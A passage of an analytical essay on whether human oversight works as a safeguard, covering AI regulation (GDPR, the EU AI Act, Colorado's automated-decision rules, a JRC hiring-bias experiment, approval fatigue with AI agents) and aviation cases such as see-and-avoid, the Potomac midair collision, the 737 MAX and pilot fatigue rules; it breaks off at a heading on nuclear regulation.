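Article 14 at least concerns what the overseer is able to do, but many other rules depend mainly on whether a person takes part at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world that require or give guidance on human oversight of government algorithms. They include proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on two controversial kinds of tool (risk scores in criminal justice and a system for screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania). Green found the documents by searching legislation, academic work, news and vendors' documentation, then grouped them by the principle each one emphasised.

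Twenty of the 41 policies, all of them proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Other policies stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The strictest require a meaningful human contribution. Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

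Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having an overseer reassures people and gives vendors and agencies a junior official to blame when things go wrong. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm.

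The claim about performance fits the experiments on automation bias if it means only that overseers are unreliable, since they do catch some errors. The claim about reassurance is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the option of adding an overseer, which can't be learned from a survey of policy documents. The collection also wasn't a random sample, so the figure of 20 out of 41 is only a rough guide to how common the "solely" approach is. But Green also noticed that policies and guidance rarely cite evidence on how people work with algorithms, and that those which do usually express reservations, particularly about over-reliance. Their drafters discount the limits of oversight without denying them, because they mention the problem but still rely on the overseer.

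The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a decision is arguably no longer solely automated if an official clicks "approve" after every recommendation. The EU's highest court has narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at whether the final decision to grant a loan was decisively based on the automated score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

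The AI Act has a loophole that lets a provider decide for itself, before a system goes on the market, that the system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive area. One possible reason is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 and the duty concerning automation bias then do not apply, although a person who only consults the system can still rely on it too much.

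The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further than either law. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists common assumptions about overseers that the EDPS considers wrong, including that they know what to do, can do it and have the authority to overrule the machine. It gives examples of each. In Poland, advisers at job centres could change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia, officials were formally responsible for checking automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but performance targets rewarded them for how many they issued.

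The EDPS proposes that deployers treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Its recommended remedies include allowing enough time for each review, holding regular external audits, and having the person make a judgement before seeing the machine's. These remedies would change the overseer's task, but they have no legal force because the paper discusses technology and does not aim to interpret the law.

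### Colorado's presumption

Colorado law does have a similar presumption. In May 2026 the state's governor signed a law on automated decision-making technology, replacing an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), organisations that use covered technology for consequential decisions have to notify the people concerned, and explain more if the decision goes against them. Coverage depends on whether the technology's output "materially influenced" the decision, so the state needed a way to determine this.

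The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) contains the attorney general's first draft, which presumed material influence whenever the technology did such things as narrow the options or produce a score, rank or recommendation. The draft also listed four questions for deciding whether the influence was too small to count: whether the decision maker had seen the output before deciding, whether the decision agreed with it, whether the person had seen the primary evidence or only the output, and whether the person's judgement was independent.

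The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If an employer reviews an AI score or recommendation about a job applicant before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had "the time reasonably necessary", the authority and the expertise to do so. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't.

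An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must comply with the rest of the law, but it does not have to change the system or the recruiter's workload. It must explain the technology's role to rejected applicants within 30 days, and the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law says they can request meaningful human review. The employer has 45 days to complete that review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The reviewer therefore won't get a new AI recommendation, but may still know the original decision.

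Colorado's rules do better than most on the three questions, and the answer is no only for the last. They contain no number for a human limit, but an official can investigate whether the "time reasonably necessary" condition was met, and the employer has to supply the evidence. One kind of evidence looks easy to manufacture, because an employer can point to a decision that went against the AI's output. A company could therefore improve its record by rejecting a few recommendations for no good reason.

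Business groups opposed such a broad presumption. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted an exemption for general-purpose AI tools whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. It preferred California's threshold, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado to narrow the presumption to what the statute requires and to publish an estimate of the compliance costs. The costs are a fair concern, but CCIA's exemption would bring back the assumption that people with the authority to disagree with the output will do so.

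Both states' rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so lawyers will be able to compare the two thresholds in practice. The comparison may be slow to start because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's law, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

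### A test with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. As a stand-in for work, these people added up numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from an applicant's profile who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other things, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

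In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see grades from the fair AI and 477 to see grades from the generic AI. They told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured. This warning was more specific than Article 14 requires, although it concerned the AI's bias rather than people's tendency to follow the AI.

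The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic one. The fair AI didn't remove the bias in favour of Germans.

The professionals didn't follow either AI closely, which suggests that this wasn't automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. They often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreements didn't cancel out its bias.

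The payment scheme makes the result hard to apply directly to Article 14. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Nobody paid them to be fair or told them that their job was to catch discrimination. Someone who followed the generic AI despite the warning may have noticed the bias and preferred the money. The amounts were small, about six euros for human resources staff and less for bankers, and choosing between short profiles on a screen is a much simplified version of either job. The study also tested how people make decisions with advice, and it provides little evidence about vigilance because the generic AI's grades were biased throughout, so the overseer didn't have to wait for a rare failure.

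Real employers also have goals other than fairness, so the experiment's conflict of interest is not entirely artificial. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends relying less on individual overseers and more on a system that includes technical measures, organisational change and monitoring of outcomes. The centre published this after the EU had adopted the Act, hoping to influence the standards and guidelines for implementing it.

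Studies in medicine come closer to testing whether overseers catch individual errors. The EDPS describes one from 2023 in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in short written cases. Wrong recommendations that came with a simple explanation made their choices less accurate. This weakens the assumption in Article 14 that interpretation tools will help overseers read the output correctly. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. A provider therefore can't assume that an explanation helps, and would have to test it with the people who will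 use it.

Warnings and training can also reduce bias somewhat. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people's decisions mirrored the AI's bias. Bias dropped by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, but, as with Skitka's explanation, most of it remained.

### What an approval rate shows

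Outside experiments, the only available figure is often how frequently overseers accept the machine's recommendations. Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not show whether the officers were rubber-stamping the recommendations or VioGén was usually right.

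Hit and false-alarm rates make it clearer what is missing. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are faulty, *h* the share of faulty outputs that the overseer rejects (the hit rate) and *f* the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects (the false-alarm rate). Then:

share rejected = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two overseers can have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are faulty. An ideal overseer rejects exactly those 50 and approves 95 per cent. An overseer who reads nothing and rejects one recommendation in 20 at random also approves about 95 per cent, but catches only two or three of the 50.

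A high approval rate can prove that oversight is failing, but only if the system's error rate is known from another source. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are faulty and the overseer rejects only 50, at least 50 faulty ones get through. Even frequent rejections can't prove that oversight works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often went against the AI's grades, but the generic AI still shifted their choices against women.

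Regulators also cannot tell from an approval rate why people approve. The Polish advisers' managers discouraged them from changing classifications, and would have discouraged more attentive advisers too. A regulator who responded to the approval rate by ordering training in automation bias would have missed a large part of the problem.

These difficulties are worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or running commands, and may ask the user's permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Each request also delays the task the user is trying to finish. The volunteers in the 1993 complacency experiment were in a comparable position, since they neglected the automation only when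 they had other work to do.

Each request is also hard to judge. To tell whether a command is safe, the user may need to know what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next, and agents produce this information faster than people can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. Users can also approve a series of steps that they would never have approved as a whole, since an error in one step carries over into later ones.

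The position paper takes much of its evidence on fatigue from users' own accounts and from older kinds of automation, so it gives good reasons to expect poor oversight but doesn't measure how poor it is. A developer's approval figures would not be enough to measure it either. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a user who stops exactly the harmful actions approves 99.95 per cent of requests, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. To tell these users apart, the developer would have to know which of the approved actions were harmful.

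## Why did aviation set limits for tired pilots but keep relying on pilots to see and react?

The FAA has had decades to learn what pilots can see, how fast they respond and how they perform when tired. It caps the hours that airline pilots may work, but it still relies on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The rule in the eCFR that "vigilance shall be maintained by each person operating an aircraft" applies whether pilots fly on instruments or navigate by eye.

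### Twelve and a half seconds

The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular, gives a figure for how long it takes a pilot to see and avoid another aircraft.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide whether to turn left or right | 4.0 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 |
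| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

The figures come from the US Navy's aviation safety centre. Pilots spend most of the time understanding the situation and choosing what to do. Timing starts once the object is in view, so the figures exclude the time spent searching the sky.

Multiplying the total by the closing speed gives the distance at which a pilot has to spot the other aircraft. Two light aeroplanes that meet head-on at 120 knots each close at 240 knots, or about 123 metres a second, so they cover about 1.5 kilometres in 12.5 seconds. An article in the FAA safety library describes a jet and a light twin-engined aeroplane closing at about 750 miles an hour, which would cover 4.2 kilometres in the same time. At that distance, a fuselage 1.5 metres wide seen from the front covers little more than a sixtieth of a degree, which is close to the finest detail normal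 eyesight can make out. The article uses a shorter response time, 10 seconds, and still concludes that these two aircraft will be too close by the time their pilots can first detect each other.

The pilot also has to be looking in the right direction. People can identify an object only within a central band of about 10 to 15 degrees, and an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the window, so it attracts little attention. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write aviation rules, cites a mathematical model of the problem in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In this model, when two aircraft close at only 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft does not reach 85 per cent until 12 seconds before the collision, which is half a second too late by the FAA's table. The second pilot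 might do better, and if the two pilots' chances were independent, both would miss in only about 2 per cent of cases. But haze and a cluttered background can hamper both of them.

So the FAA has stated the limit as a number, but nobody has to show that pilots on a given route will have 12.5 seconds, or change the route if they won't. The 2016 version of the circular, the FAA's *AC 90 48D CHG 1*, warned that a small or fast object could be a serious threat unless pilots had some other means of detecting it, but it also told pilots to remain constantly alert. The 2022 version accepts that the limits of see-and-avoid endanger even "the most diligent pilot", yet it names "the failure to adhere to the see-and-avoid concept" as the main cause of midair collisions.

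### What the early studies found

Hobbs (1991), in *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, reviewed the research for Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation. Two light aircraft had collided in good visibility at Coolangatta, Queensland, in 1988, killing four people. The 12.5-second figure was already in the FAA's guidance, in a 1983 circular.

Two American studies had estimated how often see-and-avoid works. Graham and Orr calculated in 1970 that it prevented 97 per cent of possible collisions when aircraft closed at 101 to 199 knots, but only 47 per cent above 400 knots. A 1975 study for the FAA concluded that it usually worked but that the remaining risk was unacceptable. A method that prevents most collisions can still be too weak to rely on when one failure may kill a hundred people.

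The evidence that Hobbs considered most damning came from flight trials by John Andrews. Twenty-four pilots flew a light aeroplane across country, believing that they were in a study of workload, with instructions to call out any traffic they saw. Andrews did not tell them that another aircraft would fly several near-collision courses towards them. Although they were cruising and had little else to do, they saw the other aircraft in only 36 of 64 encounters, or 56 per cent. They already had a reason and the time to look, so a further reminder would probably have achieved little. In the same line of research, traffic alerts that told pilots where to look made a search about eight times as effective.

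Hobbs attributed these failures to limits of human sight and information processing that all pilots share, not to poor airmanship. The review recommended some training in how to scan, but its main advice was to rely less on see-and-avoid. Hobbs wanted scheduled flights never to depend solely on unalerted see-and-avoid, in which nobody tells the pilot that traffic is near.

Australia's aviation regulator replied in 1998 that it would educate pilots and promote radio alerts. It also thought the limits of vision had been publicised so much that people risked discounting its benefits, so it would "continue to emphasise the requirement to be vigilant". In 2001 it rejected the word "never". It argued that providing controlled airspace wherever scheduled services fly would take resources out of proportion to the risk, and that pilots who grow used to radio alerts may look out less. The argument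 about resources is serious for a remote airfield with a few flights a day. The argument about complacency also has some support, given how people behave around automation that usually works, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the alerts as to do without them.

The same regulator rejected an equipment change on similar grounds. Hobbs had recommended replacing red beacons with white strobe lights because people see strobes better against dark backgrounds. The regulator replied that the change would reduce risk only marginally, which could not justify the cost to the industry.

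Australia still uses see-and-avoid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which succeeded the bureau Hobbs worked for, repeats the 1991 conclusion but notes that pilots must still use the method in several kinds of airspace, with radio calls to help them.

The United States planned to have a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on every large passenger aircraft by the mid-1990s. TCAS warns of nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA therefore doesn't rely only on pilots' diligence to prevent collisions. But TCAS gives no instructions to manoeuvre close to the ground, so pilots near an airport must still do much of the work of avoiding other aircraft by sight.

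### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had charted along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was approaching runway 33, on the opposite bank. According to the NTSB, a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed out over the water.

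Controllers at the airport kept helicopters and aeroplanes apart mainly by "visual separation", in which a helicopter pilot who reported seeing an aeroplane could take over responsibility for avoiding it. No minimum distance then applied. Otherwise, the two aircraft had to stay 1.5 miles apart sideways or 500 feet apart vertically, a design constraint that controllers could check on a screen.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet near a bridge about 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot answered almost immediately that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation. He could probably see the lights of at least four aircraft close together in that direction, and the NTSB concluded that he likely identified the wrong one. Because of poor radio reception, the crew had not heard the word "circling", a clue that the jet would leave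 the line of aircraft heading for the main runway. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked again whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction. The instructor again reported the traffic in sight. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, while the FAA's table allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft and react.

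The instructor's mistake was understandable. In the previous year, only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals had used runway 33, and some Army pilots who flew Route 4 had never encountered an arrival on that runway. He was also coaching the other pilot and wearing night vision goggles, which narrow the field of view. The NTSB found that helicopter crews and controllers had gradually come to treat visual separation as routine. Another Army instructor admitted sometimes reporting distant traffic in sight before seeing it.

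The controller was supposed to be a further safeguard. He was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, 12 aircraft by the last minute and a half before the collision, and had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier that evening with ten. An alarm in the tower activated 26 seconds before the collision, and he responded in about six seconds, which was fairly quick given that an estimated 81 to 87 per cent of such alarms are nuisances. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to a Senate committee, NTSB chair Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. Homendy also explains that a controller who has heard a pilot promise to stay clear will expect the pilot to do so, and finds it harder to notice if the pilot doesn't.

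The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. That left more than 12.5 seconds, but the announcement did not tell the crew where to look, and they were too low for TCAS to tell them how to manoeuvre. A newer kind of display, which uses the positions that aircraft broadcast, would have given its first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have shown a similar warning 48 seconds before. But flying low was so demanding that they did not usually look at the tablets, and their helmets couldn't receive the tablets' sound.

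### Warnings before the crash

Controllers had seen the danger much earlier. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB found no record of the proposal or any reply.

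The controllers' group did not get the design change it had asked for. It also proposed a much weaker measure, marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart so that pilots and controllers would be more vigilant there. The aircraft later collided at one of those spots. The FAA's charting office had declined the proposal because "hotspots" were for movements on the ground and the specification for this kind of chart did not include them.

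Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. They came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. The counts do not show how many of the pilots had each other in sight, so most of the encounters may have looked like normal operations. TCAS instructions to manoeuvre were less frequent near this airport than the national average, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7. But TCAS does not issue these instructions at low altitude, so that rate excludes the encounters nearest the runway.

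The helicopter route made no allowance for altimeter error or for the limits of eyesight, which counts against the idea that regulators take only the limits of machines seriously. Known, permitted errors in the helicopters' altimeters could add up to more than 100 feet, and pilots were allowed to stray a further 100 feet either way from their altitude. Either could exceed the 75-foot gap. The NTSB concluded that the FAA and the Army had both failed to notice this incompatibility, and that the crew probably believed they were below the 200-foot limit when they were above it. On that stretch of the route, 260 of 523 flights had exceeded the limit at some point.

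### After the crash

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It then cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation "without consideration for the limitations of the see-and-avoid concept". After these, it listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter error.

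The board made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It wanted the FAA to separate helicopter routes vertically from approach paths, require traffic displays with audible alerts, and study whether collision-avoidance systems could give instructions at lower altitudes. In simulations of this accident, a newer system that could do so cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. The board also asked for limits on how long tower supervisors may work at their positions. For visual separation, it asked for training to teach controllers about the limits of see-and-avoid. This remedy is surprisingly mild, given that the board had just repeated its view that greater pilot diligence cannot overcome those limits.

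The FAA went further, closing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025 and cutting arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, a limit it later raised to 30. In March 2026 it suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes in the busiest classes of US airspace (FAA, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & Federal Aviation Administration Announce New Measure*, 2026). Controllers now have to use radar to keep the two at set distances. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency had found "an overreliance on pilot 'see and avoid' operations" across the country. The suspension covers more than 150 airports, according to Insurance Journal's *FAA Mandates Radar Checks on Helicopters and Planes Near DC Airport* (2026).

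The FAA has replaced reliance on diligence with a design constraint for those encounters. It accepted that helicopters may have to wait or change route, and that airline flights may have to give way to urgent medical or police missions. It did not change the duty of vigilance in the regulations, and the suspension applies only between helicopters and aeroplanes, not between two aeroplanes. In May 2026 the FAA said it had addressed several of the board's recommendations and was still evaluating the others, some of which would need new rules or technical standards.

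### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

The 12.5 seconds in the FAA's circular didn't affect anyone's design, but an assumption about pilots' reactions used in certifying Boeing's 737 MAX made the plane's design less safe.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered the software repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had considered unintended activation and classed the hazard as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it at once. A milder category requires less protection against failure, which helps explain why the software depended on a single sensor.

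A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA's circular on collisions allows four seconds just for deciding which way to turn. The tasks are different, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that response time depends heavily on what the person has to work out before acting.

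The NTSB examined the assumption in a September 2019 report on the MAX's safety assessment. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the software move the tail surface it controlled, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this in real life. The same fault also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews therefore had to interpret several warnings at once, while Boeing's test pilots had only the aircraft's movement to interpret. The NTSB found that the accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Neither did the crew of an earlier Indonesian flight with the same fault, who landed safely.

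The crew on that earlier flight had the same fault in the same aircraft but the opposite outcome, which is a reason to test more than a few pilots and not to conclude that pilots could never have coped. The NTSB didn't propose a better number than four, but it recommended that the FAA have manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts a failure would produce. It also recommended that the FAA develop sound methods, with the help of human factors specialists, for checking assumptions about how pilots respond.

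Boeing then changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before the FAA let the aircraft return to service in late 2020. That December, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to make safety assessments account for realistic pilot response times. It also required new airliners to have a modern alerting system that helps crews tell which warnings matter, although Congress later exempted two further versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

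The original assessment used a number for human reaction that nobody had checked under realistic conditions. The number looked like a design constraint, but the assessment used it to justify the design rather than to limit it.

### Hours that an inspector can count

The FAA did more to build rules around fatigue than around any other human limit. Rules had limited American airline pilots' flying hours since the 1930s. In the 2000s they still allowed a working day of up to about 16 hours, however early it started, and airlines could cut the rest between working days to eight hours, including the journey to a hotel. The FAA had proposed stricter limits in 1995 but never completed them.

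On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed them forward. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to get to work, and the captain had spent the night before in the airline's crew room. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but could not determine how much this contributed to the accident and left it out of the probable cause. The evidence that fatigue caused this crash was weaker than the later evidence that see-and-avoid failed over the Potomac.

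The victims' families campaigned for new rules, and in 2010 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to set limits on pilots' hours within a year, based on the best available scientific information. The science was quite well developed. In a 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who spent six hours a night or less in bed for two weeks ended up doing as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, yet they rated themselves as only slightly sleepy. A rule that leaves pilots to judge their own tiredness therefore depends on a judgement that tired people make poorly.

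The FAA published the new limits in January 2012 as Part 117 of its regulations, and they took effect two years later. They work as follows for a normal crew of two.

- The longest permitted duty period runs from nine to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. A pilot who reports at eight in the morning for two flights may be on duty for 14 hours, and one who reports at one in the morning for nine.
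- Time at the controls may not exceed eight or nine hours, again depending on the start time.
- Before each duty period the pilot must have ten hours of rest, with the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep.
- Every week must include at least 30 consecutive hours free from duty.

An inspector can check an airline's records against these limits, and an airline that cannot staff a flight within them has to find other pilots or change the schedule. Part 117 does, however, let a captain agree to extend a duty period by up to two hours when something unforeseen happens, and it lets an airline use a different system of limits if the airline shows the FAA that the system is at least as safe.

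The fatigue rule also relies partly on pilots' diligence. Pilots have to affirm before each flight that they are fit for duty, and airlines have to train them about fatigue. The FAA did not limit commuting, so a pilot can still cross the country overnight to reach work and must judge whether that leaves enough rest. The hours set by the rule can guarantee only a chance to sleep.

### Why cargo pilots were left out

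The FAA's 2010 proposal also covered cargo airlines. The final rule made the new limits optional for them and kept the older limits for those that did not opt in. No one suggested that cargo pilots tire less easily, and they might tire more easily because many of them fly at night.

The FAA excluded cargo airlines because it calculated that the costs of including them would outweigh the benefits. It estimated that the rule would cost these airlines $306 million over ten years, or $214 million after discounting future costs. Preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth between about $20 million and $33 million, depending on the number of crew on board, so the rule would have had to prevent at least six or seven crashes in a decade to justify its cost. US officials valued each prevented death at roughly $6 million, so preventing a cargo crash was worth less than preventing a passenger crash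 mostly because cargo aircraft carry fewer people.

The FAA's main estimate put the passenger rule's discounted cost at $297 million, more than its benefits of $247 million, though the benefits would rise to $470 million if a larger aircraft were to crash. The agency adopted the rule under a statute that required one. The UPS pilots' union sued over the exclusion of cargo. The FAA found errors in its first analysis and redid it, but the new version was even less favourable to including cargo. A federal appeals court let the exclusion stand in 2016.

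The calculation leaves out the risk that a cargo aircraft will crash into a neighbourhood or collide with a passenger flight using the same runways and airspace. In August 2013 a UPS aircraft crashed on its approach to Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB counted the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor, though it attributed this partly to how she had used her time off, which no duty limit could have controlled. Still, the exclusion clearly shows a regulator accepting that a human limit is real but declining to act on it because of the cost. The Australian regulator reasoned in much the same way about strobe lights.

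### One pilot at the controls

A recent European decision went the other way. Aircraft makers had been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would allow airlines to use smaller crews on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study's results, published in 2025, did not provide enough evidence that it could be, given current cockpits.

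Most of the study's concerns were about people. A pilot alone at the controls may become drowsy or fall ill without anyone noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. A resting pilot called back in an emergency will need time to wake up fully and understand the situation. Even a toilet break becomes a safety problem. EASA responded by keeping the two-pilot arrangement and turning to research on "smart" cockpits that could support the crew better, rather than by requiring lone pilots to stay alert.

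### What differed between the cases

| Rule or assessment | Does it state a human limit as a number or testable condition? | Must anyone show that people meet it? | Must the task or machine change if they do not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| See-and-avoid | Only in guidance (12.5 seconds) | No | No |
| Visual separation of helicopters | No | The pilot only had to report the traffic in sight | Only if the pilot did not report it |
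| Radar separation since March 2026 | No, it sets distances between aircraft that do not depend on eyesight | Not needed | Controllers must keep the aircraft apart |
| 737 MAX assessment | Yes (four seconds) | Boeing had to support its assumption, but tested it without the alerts | In principle |
| Part 117 | Yes (hours of duty, flying and rest) | Airlines must keep within the hours | The airline must change the schedule or the crew |
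| One pilot in the cruise | Equal safety with two pilots | Those who want the change must show it | Two pilots stay at the controls |

Fatigue is easier to measure than lookout, the pilot's watch for other aircraft. Hours of duty and rest are a fair substitute for measuring alertness, and the airline controls them. Lookout has no such record, and regulators don't test it in service, although they test airport baggage screeners by slipping images of weapons into the queue. But this explains only part of the difference in regulation, because the FAA could measure how far helicopters were from the nearest aeroplane without measuring how well their pilots were looking out. It already had separation standards of 1.5 miles and 500 feet, and controllers waived them thousands of times.

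Controllers waived the standard distances because doing so kept traffic moving. One controller called visual separation "paramount" to efficient operations at the airport, according to the NTSB. It helped every day, and for years there was no collision on Route 4 to weigh against that benefit. Applying the standard distances all the time would have meant holding helicopters and making some airliners go around, and controllers would have noticed those delays immediately. Duty limits also cost money, but Congress had ordered the FAA to adopt them by a deadline. The working group that wanted to move the helicopter route had no comparable order to support it.

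The harm a failure would cause also matters more than the severity of the human limit. Passenger and cargo pilots need the same amount of sleep, but only passenger pilots got the stricter hours. Regulators might also have discounted a machine's limit if a cost-benefit test had shown so few lives to save, and the altimeter errors on Route 4 went unnoticed without any such test. These cases support the claim that regulators discount human limits, but only partly support the claim that they do so because the limits are human.

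The burden of proof may have made the most difference in the European case. Flying with one pilot at the controls would have been new, so its supporters had to show that it was as safe as current practice. Hobbs cites a description of see-and-avoid as a maritime idea that originally suited slow ships. But it was already current practice, so at Washington the people who doubted it had to make the case for change. The FAA's own order required annual reviews of the helicopter routes there, but the agency could not produce records of them.

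## How did nuclear regulation come to put times and probabilities on control-room operators?

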